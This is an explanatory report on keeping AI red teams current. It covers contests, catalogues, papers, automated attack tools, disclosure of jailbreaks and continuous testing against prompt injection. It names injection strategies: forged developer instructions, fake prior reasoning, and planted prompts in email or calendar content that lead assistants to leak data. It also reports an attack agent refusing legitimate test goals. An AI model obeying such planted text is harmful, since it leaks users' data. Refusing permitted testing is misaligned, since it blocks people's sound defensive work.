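Red-teamers may spend hours with violent, hateful or sexual material. Content moderators do too, but red-teamers also have to get the model to produce it. Gillespie and colleagues describe testers who take on the role of a harasser or trafficker, invent a plan such a person might use, and then assess the model's output. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2025) reports that red-teamers have suffered guilt, nightmares and intrusive thoughts. It also cites research in which people felt worse about themselves as they became better at the job.

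Knowing that the other party is a machine may not prevent this. Pendse and colleagues cite an experiment in which participants gave electric shocks to a virtual character. The participants showed signs of stress even though they knew she wasn't real, and more so when they could see and hear her than when they only read her words. Testing a voice assistant may therefore be more distressing than testing a text chatbot.

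The burden often falls on people with little power to refuse it. In one government project that Ren and colleagues describe, six junior red-teamers faced 17 senior engineers, and elsewhere the team was four part-time interns. At another company, men who were uncomfortable testing for AI-generated pornography moved to other work or left, until only women were doing it. Most of the companies offered no formal psychological support.

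Some protections are easy to provide. Anthropic's early study *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) gave its testers specific warnings, encouraged breaks, and paid them for their time instead of setting quotas. Reviewers could preview conversations and skip any they didn't want to read. Pendse and colleagues suggest borrowing from actors, who talk through a disturbing role afterwards and use small rituals to step out of it. A red-teamer might use a separate computer profile for attacks and close it at the end of a session. Managers could also vary assignments so that nobody spends every week on the same kind of abuse. These ideas come from other professions, and researchers don't yet know how well they work for red-teamers.

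Offering a therapist is not enough if insecure jobs, performance targets or confidentiality agreements discourage workers from seeking help. Gillespie and colleagues therefore criticise organisers who conclude that an event was safe because nobody visited the therapists on call. Automation doesn't remove exposure to disturbing content as long as people check the results. Feffer and colleagues used one model to write their attacks and another to score them, but still came across accounts of murder, abuse and self-harm when they read the output.

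## How do red teams learn of new attacks?

Red teams learn of new attacks from shared catalogues, public contests, research papers and software tools, reports of real attacks, and outsiders who find flaws. These sources often lack either speed or careful checking. In March 2026, for example, a version of LiteLLM with a backdoor was available on the software site PyPI for three hours. It was downloaded nearly 47,000 times in that period, according to Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* (2026). Dozens of agent frameworks use LiteLLM to reach language models, and no catalogue could have been updated in time to warn their users.

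| Channel | What it supplies | Usual delay | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catalogues | Classes of attack, with countermeasures | A month to a year | Wording that works on current models |
| Contests | Thousands of working attacks | Months, for the public | Routes the organisers left out |
| Papers and tools | Methods in detail, sometimes with code | Short, once the authors publish | Whether a method works on a given product |
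| Reports of real attacks | Evidence of what attackers do | Days to more than a year | Attacks that nobody noticed or admitted |
| Outside researchers | Specific flaws in specific systems | Varies, and some reports get no reply | Other companies with the same flaw |

### Shared catalogues

MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. The catalogue sorts attacks by tactic (what the attacker is trying to achieve at each stage) and technique (how they do it), and includes countermeasures and case studies. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) lists 18 updates between June 2021 and October 2025, sometimes more than six months apart. ATLAS has since moved to monthly releases, as Cunningham and Dotter (2026) report in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*.

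MITRE's ATLAS catalogue is growing quickly. In September 2025 it had 66 techniques, 46 narrower sub-techniques and 33 case studies. EC-Council, which certifies security professionals, has more recently counted 170 techniques, probably including sub-techniques, and 57 case studies. Part of the growth comes from people writing down attacks they already knew, rather than from attackers inventing new ones, because sixteen companies, including Microsoft and CrowdStrike, had joined a MITRE project to extend ATLAS.

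ATLAS labels each technique by the strength of the evidence for it. A "feasible" technique has worked in research, a "demonstrated" one has worked in a red-team exercise or on a realistic system, and a "realized" one has appeared in a real attack. A team with little time could start with the realized techniques, then use the others to anticipate future attacks. MITRE now also writes rapid reports for urgent cases. One from February, on the agent OpenClaw, identified the techniques that attackers most depend on (MITRE Center for Threat-Informed Defense, 2026).

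OWASP's two lists are shorter, with ten risks each, and change less often. The third edition of the list for language-model applications came out on August 4, 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. The list for agents, OWASP GenAI Security Project's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications for 2026* (2025), came out in December 2025 and was still the current edition in late November 2026. In a post introducing it, Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025) linked six of its ten entries to named incidents, such as EchoLeak, in which hidden prompts made an assistant leak data without any visible sign.

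An annual list of risks might help a red team decide what to test first, but it can't keep up with each month's new attacks. For its 2026 language-model list, OWASP checked its experts' opinions against a record of incidents for the first time. It gathered 7,714 incidents, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify, according to ReversingLabs. Prompt injection ranked first in the experts' vote but twelfth in the incident record.

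RockCyber's *Two witnesses disagree about prompt injection. Neither one is lying* (2026) reports a Cohen's kappa of 0.20 between the two rankings, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The 90% confidence interval runs from −0.16 to 0.57, so the rankings may agree no better than chance. The vote was also small, with roughly 29 practitioners according to RockCyber, although the OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) credits hundreds of experts with contributing to the list. OWASP still gave the vote three-quarters of the weight so that one unusual year of incidents would not distort the ranking.

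OWASP thinks prompt injection is rare in the record because companies work hard to stop it. RockCyber points out that vulnerability databases list flaws in particular versions of particular products, whereas prompt injection has no version number and often no patch. RockCyber's explanation is more convincing, because OWASP's would require most companies to have good defences, and the adaptive tests suggest that few do.

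RockCyber recommends spending first on risks that rank high in both the vote and the record. One is excessive agency, giving a model more tools, permissions or independence than it needs, which rose from sixth place to third in 2026. Following this advice, the company with the email assistant would first test what the assistant can send without approval.

### Public contests

Contests give red teams many working attacks at once. From March 8 to April 6, 2025, almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 by attacking agents in 44 simulated settings, such as shopping and healthcare. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that they made 1.8 million attempts against 22 models and succeeded over 60,000 times, breaking every model repeatedly. Instructions hidden in outside content succeeded in 27.1% of user sessions, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly into the chat.

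The organisers turned 4,700 of the successful attacks into a private test. Most agents failed in nearly all the settings within 10 to 100 attempts, including agents running on two models that were not in the contest. Attacks that beat the more robust models also tended to beat the weaker ones, so those attacks are the most useful to collect.

Keeping the test private prevents misuse and stops developers from tuning their models to it. It also keeps the email assistant's owner from downloading the attacks, so the owner's red team would have to write its own from the published descriptions of common strategies. These strategies include forging instructions from the developer, inserting fake reasoning so that the model seems to have already approved a request, and pretending that a new session has begun.

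A follow-up contest also required that the agent's final reply not reveal the attack. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts and succeeded 8,648 times. Success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Successes kept rising in proportion to attempts, so contestants were not running out of attacks that worked. However, the organisers removed only exact duplicates, so many of the successes may be variations on a few ideas.

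Unlike a stranger sending an email, contestants could also see the agent's conversation with its user and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. But they could put their text only where the organisers allowed, so contests are better for finding new wordings for attacks than new ways to get them to the agent.

Dziemian and colleagues hope to hold a contest every quarter with new scenarios and current models. Gray Swan, the company behind both contests, relaunched its Arena platform for agents on October 20, 2026. According to *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026), the first competition offered $300,000 in prizes, sponsored by Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI, and released new scenarios every week until November 2.

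Finding enough good contestants may become harder, which matters because a few skilled people produce a large share of the successful attacks. The best performer on the original Arena was a Melbourne lawyer who was good at tricking chatbots, but attacking an agent takes more technical skill. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that fewer people are now both able and willing to do it. The new Arena has beginners' challenges and training certificates to bring in more contestants.

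### Research papers and tools

Papers usually describe an attack in more detail than a catalogue does, and defenders can read about the method before criminals use it. Google searched a public archive of web pages for instructions aimed at AI systems and found that malicious ones increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. But most seemed to be experiments or pranks by individual website owners, who had not copied the advanced methods in recent papers, according to the Google post quoted in Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web*.

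This suggests that red teams have some time to prepare after a paper appears, though the evidence is limited. SecurityWeek explains that Google searched for known patterns, so it could have missed new ones. An archive of public web pages also contains no private email, where an attacker would probably target the company's assistant.

Open-source tools such as Microsoft's PyRIT, NVIDIA's Garak and Promptfoo save testers from having to program each published method themselves. Together, such tools offer hundreds of ways to transform a prompt, and Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested* observes that the collection has grown faster than any operator can master it. Programs can do some of the reading and selection. But a tool contains only what somebody has added to it, and a method that worked in a paper may fail elsewhere. For example, Hofer and colleagues' attacks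 on small open models failed against GPT-5. A red team should therefore try a new method on its own system before deciding how much it matters.

### Reports of real attacks

Developers and security companies can see what attackers do. A September 2026 report from Mandiant, Google's incident-response company, described how the criminal group TeamPCP used prompt injection against AI coding assistants and AI security scanners. In February, the malware-scanning service VirusTotal had found add-on skills for OpenClaw that looked legitimate but contained backdoors and password-stealing software.

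Mandiant also publishes findings from its own red teams. In one test, described in Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (2026), testers persuaded a company's coding assistant that it was taking part in an authorised security exercise and gave it access to an outside account on GitHub, a site for storing code. Because GitHub was on the company's list of approved sites, the assistant copied confidential code to that account. The email assistant could have the same weakness if its rules approve a file-sharing site where anyone can open an account.

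Other reports on criminals who use AI as a tool help red teams choose realistic attackers to imitate when they test for jailbreaks. Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 560 had used AI to prepare attacks, for example by writing malware, and 54 had used it to move through a network they had already entered, according to IT-Online's *What Anthropic learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyberthreats* (2026).

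The least skilled users averaged about 16 techniques and the most skilled about 20. A red team that imitates a novice by trying only one or two simple tricks may therefore underestimate what novices can now do. Anthropic rated 56% of the accounts as medium risk or higher in the second half of the period, up from 33% in the first. The data include only accounts that Anthropic caught and had enough information about, so better detection could explain part of the increase.

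Anthropic concluded that ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of cyberattacks, did not fully capture what makes attackers with AI dangerous. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) shows that the October edition added techniques that target or use AI, as well as an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government systems. OWASP had already included that breach, which exposed about 150 gigabytes of data, in its collection of incidents, according to SC Media's *AI-driven attacks target governments, cloud agents, supply chains*. Claw Times reported that OWASP's collection came out in mid-April and covered the year up to April 11. Researchers soon disclosed serious flaws in several agent products, too late for the collection to include them.

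These delays vary greatly. The earliest of Anthropic's 832 cases were more than a year old when its analysis appeared in June 2026. Many other incidents probably never become public, since a company has little reason to disclose that, for example, its assistant leaked a customer list. In August 2026, an industry alliance proposed a confidential exchange in which companies would share details of attacks, misbehaving agents and near misses. The alliance would notify those affected and look for recurring failures, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Confidentiality could encourage companies to report more, though red teams outside the alliance might learn only the general lessons.

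### Researchers with nowhere to report

Independent researchers often find jailbreaks that a developer's own team has missed, but they may not know whom to tell. In August 2026 Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the non-profit MATS Research, and Adam Gleave, the head of FAR.AI, argued in AI Frontiers that there was no safe and reliable way to report jailbreaks. Many developers have no official channel for reporting them. Those that have one usually require researchers to sign a non-disclosure agreement, and they judge the severity of each report themselves, often by unpublished criteria. Researchers may also break a developer's terms of use just by looking for harmful answers.

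The table shows what Barton-Cooper and Gleave found at five developers.

| Developer | Route for reporting a jailbreak | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Paid programme for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Researchers must apply and sign an NDA |
| Anthropic | Similar paid programme | Researchers must apply and sign an NDA |
| Anthropic | Open programme for cyberattack jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 | Unpaid, and covers one model and one kind of harm |
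| Google | Feedback buttons and a legal complaint form | No place to explain the method, and no promise of a reply |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | An email address | Barton-Cooper's report received only an automatic reply |
| Meta | None, since its security programme excludes jailbreaks | Not applicable |

Barton-Cooper's unanswered email, sent in October 2025, contained evidence that a universal jailbreak had produced step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. He and Gleave suspect that some companies ignore such reports because a written record could help people who later sue them for negligence. This is possible, but they have no direct evidence that it explains why any particular report went unanswered.

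They want developers to make four changes now. NDAs should cover harmful answers and complete prompts, but let researchers describe their work in general terms after a repair or a set period. NDAs should also let researchers inform governments and other affected developers. Developers should publish their criteria for severity and ideally allow independent appeals. Reporting programmes should run all year and cover more kinds of harm. Developers should also regularly share jailbreaks and repairs with one another.

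For the longer term, Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse. A researcher would report a jailbreak once, and the clearinghouse would judge its severity, notify every affected developer and the relevant governments, and give developers a limited time to fix it. The researcher could then publish and receive a reward funded by the developers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave base the idea on the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which has coordinated reports of software flaws since 1988.

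The essay relies mainly on its authors' experience and the programmes' published terms, but others have reached similar conclusions. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025), which introduces a paper with 34 authors, called for coordinated reporting and legal protection for researchers. *FLARE-AI* studied 12 reporting systems and consulted 49 experts at 32 organisations. It found that people who discover a flaw in several AI systems must fill out many different forms, and that recipients rarely pass reports on.

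Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) built a free tool that sends one report of an AI flaw to several recipients, including the CERT Coordination Center. According to Carnegie Mellon University, CERT's experts can then arrange disclosure with the affected companies and issue public identification numbers for flaws. When the tool launched in July 2026, they described it in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* as a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations.

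It is less clear that the rules for software flaws suit jailbreaks. Google says repairing a jailbreak takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Even so, as with GPT-5.6, blocking the reported jailbreaks may leave similar ones that still work when the waiting period ends. A clearinghouse would also be an attractive target for thieves because it would hold many dangerous jailbreaks.

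### Should researchers publish attacks?

Defenders and attackers can both learn from a published attack. Defenders can add it to their tests, check whether a company's claims are true, and look for the same weakness in other products. Publicity can also force a slow company to act. If an NDA keeps the attack secret, at most the developer that received the report benefits, and policymakers cannot judge how serious the problem is.

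Someone who copies a universal jailbreak needs little skill to use it, and may use it before any developer has responded. AI Frontiers cites reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking to get help with weapons and attacks. Attackers can also use security tools. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) describes intruders who carry out attacks at machine speed using AI frameworks of the kind made for penetration testing.

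The dispute came up in 2026 over a paper from the security company Dreadnode, whose AI agent had attacked Meta's openly released Llama Scout model. The paper included some of the model's harmful answers word for word, including malicious code and steps for making chemicals. Help Net Security questioned this, and co-author Raja Sekhar Rao Dheekonda confirmed he had not coordinated with Meta before publication. He said the work was mainly for "awareness and research demonstration". He argued that the techniques were already public, and that the greater danger was defenders failing to test their systems before attackers did.

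That is a reasonable defence of describing the techniques, but it doesn't justify printing the answers. A red team can learn which attacks worked, and how often, without reading instructions for making a chemical. Contacting Meta would have taken little effort, and Meta could have used the findings to improve its own services or later models. But nobody can recall downloaded copies of an open model, so no waiting period makes it safe to publish a working jailbreak for one.

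Dziemian and colleagues reached a better compromise by sharing different parts of their contest's attack collection with different groups. They gave each participating developer the attacks on its own models and on open models, and gave the British and American government institutes the full collection. They gave the public the testing software and 95 attacks that had worked on Qwen, an open model, but not on any of the closed models. Small companies still don't get the strongest attacks, though they can ask the organisers to run the full test on their models.

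## How far can automation keep a red team up to date?

Automation can turn published attacks into tests and run them thousands of times, which is a large part of keeping a red team up to date. It is less reliable at finding kinds of attack that nobody has described, and people still have to decide which results matter. Toolkits run attacks that a person selects. Some newer systems also search research papers for attacks to add, and the most recent agents plan a whole assessment from a goal in ordinary language.

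### Toolkits that run chosen attacks

Microsoft's red team built PyRIT for its own use and released it in February 2024. Microsoft (2024) explained that Counterfit, its 2021 tool for older kinds of machine learning, did not meet its needs for generative AI. A tester chooses a target, prompts and any "converters", which rewrite the prompts, for example by translating or encoding them. PyRIT sends the resulting prompts to the target, and a scorer judges the replies. In a more complex run, half a dozen models might compose an attack and refine it over several turns.

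The red team for the email assistant could take its 500 stored messages, have PyRIT produce each one in four languages, and send every version 20 times. That makes 40,000 attempts, far more than three people could type. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that testing at scale helps a team estimate how likely a particular failure is. They credit PyRIT with moving Microsoft's team from fully manual probing to red teaming supported by automation.

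PyRIT has become easier to use. It now has a command-line scanner and a browser interface, according to PyPI, and Microsoft (2025) built a testing service on it that offers more than 20 attack strategies. But the tester still needs to know which attacks suit the target and how to combine the converters.

Toolkits also need maintenance. PyRIT 1.0, released in July 2026, removed older programming interfaces and changed how the toolkit stores results, according to Rubinlake's *PyRIT Assess*. Teams therefore had to convert their old scripts and records. A company with regression tests written for an earlier version might have to repair them before using them to check the assistant.

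### Programs that read the papers

*AutoRedTeamer* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) automates adding new attacks to a toolkit. It searches an academic database for jailbreak papers from the past year and scores each one for novelty, difference from the attacks it already has, and reported success. It then writes code for the promising methods that don't need access to a model's internal parameters. It can also combine ideas from several papers into an attack that none of them describes.

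AutoRedTeamer tries each new attack on a small set of harmful requests. If the attack succeeds less than 30% of the time, the system revises the attack's code. It adds attacks that pass to its library. During an assessment, the system records which attacks and combinations worked, how often, and what resources they used. For each new request, it looks up similar earlier ones and uses those records to choose its next attack.

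The library started with four attacks devised by people, and AutoRedTeamer added eight. The table compares AutoRedTeamer's success on 240 harmful requests with that of the best rival automated method that refines its attacks and the best fixed template.

| Target | AutoRedTeamer | Best automated rival | Best fixed template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 82% | 67% | 63% |
| GPT-4o | 69% | 76% | 39% |
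| Mixtral-8x7B | 96% | 96% | 91% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28% | 5% | 14% |

AutoRedTeamer did much better than competing methods against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the most resistant target, but still failed on most requests. It also took little compute to run. On Llama-3.1-70B, it needed about 14 model calls per test case, plus 82 to build up the library, while the best competing method used about 60,000 calls in preparation.

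Reading papers helped AutoRedTeamer less than these results might suggest. On Llama-3.1-70B, it succeeded 75% of the time with only the four original attacks, 78% with only the attacks it added, and 82% with both sets. Still, its own additions worked about as well as attacks devised by people, which is encouraging for a team with no time to read papers.

A system like this can still give false reassurance. Zhou and colleagues warn that it may find narrow weaknesses in one model that don't exist in others. They tested only text models and left agents for future work. An attack that criminals use but nobody has written about would not appear in the academic database.

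Coding errors can also mislead a red team, since an attack that fails because of a programming mistake can look like one the model resisted. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026), a newer system for turning papers into tests, divides the work among three agents to reduce such errors. Because even small departures from the original method can change whether a jailbreak works, one agent copies prompt templates from the paper word for word, and an auditor checks the finished code line by line.

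### Agents that plan the assessment

Dreadnode's agent, whose attack on Meta's Llama Scout led to the dispute over publication, also takes over the planning. The tester types a goal, and the agent selects the attacks, writes a script to run them, collects the results and grades their severity. The tester can then ask for changes in the same conversation, such as a different attack or a longer exchange with the target. According to *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, 2026), the agent can use more than 45 attacks, 450 ways to transform a prompt and 130 scorers.

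In the Llama Scout test, the agent pursued 68 goals that involved harmful or biased content. It ran 674 attacks, totaling 7,727 trials, in about three hours, and the tester wrote no code. Dheekonda and colleagues report an attack success rate of 85%.

That figure seems too high. It matches the 573 "findings" of any severity divided by the 674 attacks, but the paper classes only 401 attacks (59.5%) as full jailbreaks, 20 as partial ones and 253 as refusals. The 573 findings appear to include 152 refusals, which is also the number of findings with a low severity grade. A stricter count would put the success rate at about 60%.

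The rates for individual methods don't fit the overall rate either. The agent used three kinds of attack, with reported success rates of 100%, 100% and 96%. If the researchers had counted these the same way as the overall rate, the overall rate would have been at least 96%.

The target was also fairly easy. Llama Scout is a mid-size open model released in April 2025, about a year before the paper appeared, so success against it is weak evidence of how well the agent would do against the best current systems. The test covered a small part of what the agent can do, and Dreadnode estimates that a full assessment takes days. Dreadnode's claim to have reduced weeks of work to hours is plausible, but no human experts tested the same target for comparison.

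The agent sometimes refused to set up legitimate tests. Dheekonda told Help Net Security that the model behind it could mistake a tester's goal for a harmful request. Models with strong safety training tend to refuse requests about subjects such as self-harm and biological weapons, which are among the most important to test, so Dreadnode used a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI to write the attacks and judge the results.

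Training can reduce this problem. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) shows that developers can turn an ordinary safety-trained model into an effective attacker, even for goals it wasn't trained on. OpenAI has also trained an attacker, GPT-Red, which Wallace and colleagues compared with human red-teamers and models without such training.

Automated attackers can also learn from their failures. In tests on AI agents, the attacker in *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) succeeded about 37% of the time in its first round, over 85% within three rounds and nearly always after ten. Three independent attempts with a 37% chance each would succeed at least once about 75% of the time (1 − 0.63³). The higher actual rate suggests that the attacker did more than retry.

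The evidence is less clear on whether programs now attack better than people. Dheekonda and colleagues cite a study of 1,674 participants and 214,271 attempts in which automated approaches succeeded 69.5% of the time and manual ones 47.6%. If participants chose their own approach, part of that gap may exist because more skilled participants were more likely to automate. In the 2025 contest, however, the human contestants collectively did better than an automated search.

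### More attacks but a weaker defence

A large number of successful attacks can look like thorough testing even when most of them use the same trick. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem with PISmith and RL-Hammer, two tools that learn to write prompt injections through reinforcement learning. *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails* (Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) had introduced RL-Hammer as a simple way to train strong attackers.

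Both tools attacked Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on 560 practice tasks. PISmith succeeded on 68.75% of the tasks and collected 7,132 working attacks. RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and collected 4,282. A company choosing between the tools based on these results would probably have picked PISmith.

He and colleagues then used each collection to retrain a separate copy of the model. They attacked both copies on 40 new tasks, using three methods that neither had been trained on. The most successful method hijacked the copy trained with PISmith's collection on 19 of the 40 tasks and the copy trained with RL-Hammer's on only 11, even though PISmith had found more attacks.

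The researchers repeated the comparison with a second model, Llama-3.1-8B, and a second way of retraining. Retraining by reward lets the model act, then rewards it for finishing the user's task without obeying the planted instruction. Retraining by example gives the model correct actions to copy. The table shows how many of the 40 tasks the most successful attack hijacked, and includes results for the researchers' own attack tool, PIPETTE-Red.

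| Model and retraining | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE-Red's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, by reward | 11 | 19 | 8 |
| Qwen3-4B, by example | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, by reward | 10 | 11 | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, by example | 6 | 8 | 2 |

PISmith's attacks produced the weaker defence in three of the four comparisons, but only the first difference was large. The others were one or two tasks, which could easily be chance. The 40 tasks were also unusually hard to defend, because the researchers chose ones on which simple attacks had already broken the unprotected Qwen3-4B (Zorz, 2026, *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands of times*). The results therefore don't measure how often an attacker would succeed in ordinary use, but they do show that a red team can't assume a bigger collection of attacks will make a better defence.

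### Rewarding new techniques

He and colleagues think the tools got stuck on a few techniques. A tool that earns a reward for every success gains little by looking for a second trick once it has one that works. It might, for example, keep telling the agent that the user's task is already finished. Both tools encourage variety, but they measure it by wording. RL-Hammer's developers had found that their tool could satisfy such a measure by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. A model that trains on thousands of versions of a few tricks may learn to resist only those.

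PIPETTE-Red rewards new techniques instead. One language model describes how each successful attack diverts the agent from its task, leaving out details such as names and account numbers. The system then reduces these descriptions to a "dictionary" of basic techniques. For each later attack, another model grades how completely the dictionary explains it, from 0 for a new technique to 1 for a familiar one. The extra reward is

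r = s × (1 − E)

where s is 1 if the attack succeeds and 0 if it fails, and E is the grade. A reworded version of an old trick might have E = 0.9 and earn 0.1, while a new technique with E = 0.2 would earn 0.8. A failed attack earns nothing, so the tool can't collect the reward by writing nonsense. The system updates the dictionary regularly so that a technique stops being profitable after the tool has used it for a while.

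The same grades give some support to the researchers' explanation. The researchers tested how well each tool's techniques accounted for a set of attacks from another source. On Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.2 and PISmith's stopped improving early in training, while PIPETTE-Red's reached about 0.6.

PIPETTE-Red's attacks also led to the strongest defence in all four comparisons. However, PIPETTE-Red broke slightly more of the practice tasks than PISmith and collected 8,299 attacks, so variety may not be the only reason. He and colleagues acknowledge that they have not ruled out other causes or checked the grading model against human judgements.

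PIPETTE also includes a retraining method that teaches the agent to check every planned action against the user's request. With the complete system, attackers who could revise their messages about 250 times hijacked at most four of the 40 tasks on each of three models. Before the retraining, they hijacked 37 of the 40 on the most vulnerable model. The attackers used a small model to write their messages, and the researchers expect that a larger effort might do better.

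The company with the email assistant could apply the same idea without training anything. If its tool finds 300 successful messages, the red team should sort them by technique before reporting the number. Perhaps 280 pretend that the employee's request is finished, and the other 20 disguise the attacker's instruction as an item on a to-do list. The team would then have two problems to fix and good reason to have the tool look for other techniques.

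### Attackers weaker than their targets

An automated attacker may also fail because its underlying model is too weak. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, tested more than 600 pairs of attacking and target models. They first removed the attackers' refusal training so that none would decline to attack. Each attacker used methods that imitate human red-teamers, such as persuasion and gradual escalation, and had up to 25 tries at each harmful request.

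More capable models were better attackers, and most were also harder to attack. Success depended mainly on the difference in capability between attacker and target, and it fell quickly once the target was more capable than the attacker. Google DeepMind's 2026 tests fit this pattern, since three weaker models never got past Gemini 4 Argon, but Argon succeeded when it attacked itself.

Panfilov and colleagues measured ability with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. If a is the attacker's score and t is the target's, their typical curve for the success rate S is

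logit(S) = 1.73 × [logit(a) − logit(t)] − 0.79

where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)), which stretches out differences near 0% and 100%. They used this curve to predict how human red-teamers would do against better models, assuming that a person would score 89.8% on the test. The table gives some values from the formula.

| Target's score on the test | Predicted success of a human red-teamer |
|---|---|
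| 80% | 64% |
| 90% | 30% |
| 95% | 11% |
| 98% | 2% |

If this is right, people who attack models by conversation will find it much harder as the models improve. But the researchers tested only models using four methods that imitate human attackers, and they point out that people keep learning and can carry a trick from one target to another. A multiple-choice test is also an indirect measure of skill at deception, although attackers' success tracked their scores in subjects such as psychology more closely than their scores in science and engineering.

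Safety training can also affect how hard a model is to break more than the model's ability does. Four early Llama models were much harder to break than their scores predicted, so Panfilov and colleagues treated them as exceptions. The UK AI Security Institute found only a weak link between models' ability and their robustness in a public attack competition. This may be compatible with Panfilov and colleagues' findings, because they included very small models as well as leading ones. Among models of similar ability, the developer's work on safeguards probably makes more difference. In 2026 the Institute's experts, with some automated help, were still breaking leading models within hours.

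The prediction is therefore more useful as a warning about relying on unaided conversation than as a forecast for red teams in general. A skilled person can use a strong model to help with attacks, and an expert who finds a flaw in the calendar connection doesn't have to outwit the target model.

The study also matters for automated testing because the best commercial models may refuse to attack, and the open models that will attack are less capable. The company with the email assistant could then test a strong model with a weak attacker and mistake the lack of successful attacks for safety. The developers of the strongest models have an advantage because they can train their own models to attack.

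Panfilov and colleagues also recommend retesting systems whenever someone releases a much stronger open model. Even if the email assistant hasn't changed, anyone could now download a better model to attack it with.

### Which tasks still need people?

Automation works best when an attack has a clear goal and a program can check whether the attack reached it. For the email assistant, a program can check the server's records for whether the customer list left the company, so automated red teaming could run the known attacks every night, try variations on them, and add methods from new papers. These tasks take up much of a red-teamer's time, and people are likely to do them less consistently than a program would.

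People are still better than automated tools at attacks with little precedent. Dheekonda told Help Net Security that skilled humans outperform his agent at long, subtle plans, social engineering that depends on context, new chains of exploits, and new attack surfaces. His commercial interest in the agent makes this admission more credible. When the company connects the assistant to its calendar, a person should first work out how an outsider could use an invitation in an attack. A program can then try hundreds of versions of that attack.

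People must also choose the goals. An agent can try to extract a file, but the sales manager knows that leaking next month's discounts would do harm and that leaking an old price list would not. The security tester might notice that the written goals cover only theft and add one about a stranger changing a customer's delivery address.

Finally, somebody has to review the results. At five minutes each, the 573 findings from the Llama Scout test would take one person about 48 hours, or 16 times as long as the agent took to produce them. Sorting the findings by technique would help, since the reviewer could then examine a few examples of each. The reviewer should also check some attacks that the program scored as failures, in case some succeeded.

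## What does continuous testing and repair look like in practice?

In continuous testing, the red team reruns its old attacks and tries new ones whenever the system or the attacks on it change. Someone then decides which findings matter, engineers repair those weaknesses, and the team tests again. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic have each described parts of this cycle, but some publish much more than others about how well it works.

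### What starts a test?

It makes more sense for a company to test the email assistant whenever something happens that could alter the result than to test it every month, because the assistant might change the day after a test. The supplier might replace the model, or the company might connect a new tool or data source. A researcher might publish an attack that seems to apply to the assistant, or an employee might report that it did something strange. Smaller edits, such as new wording in the standing instructions, should get at least a quick check.

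Google looks for new attacks on its Gemini model inside Workspace, the company's office software. *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) lists four sources: human red-teamers, automated attack programs, outside researchers whom Google rewards for their reports, and attacks posted on blogs or social media. Google also holds live hacking events, where invited researchers attack features before release.

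### Old attacks first, then new ones

Regression tests come first because they take little time and money, but Google DeepMind's work on Gemini shows why they aren't enough. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company trained Gemini 2.5 to ignore planted instructions. Attacks that the researchers had developed against Gemini 2.0 succeeded 92% of the time on that model but only 18% of the time on Gemini 2.5.

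The researchers then developed new attacks against Gemini 2.5. The attacker tried to get a user's passport number by making the model either email it or write it into a shared calendar event. The table shows how often the best attack from each method succeeded.

| Method | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree of attacks, which refines the most promising texts | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
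| Actor-critic, in which one model writes and another suggests improvements | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam search, which adds random text and keeps what helps | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

The average fell from about 89% to 42%, so the training helped. But anyone relying on the old attacks would have thought the new model much safer than it was. Google's training data included the email tool but not the calendar tool, which may be why the tree of attacks still worked so well through the calendar. That can't fully explain it, though, because beam search failed completely there.

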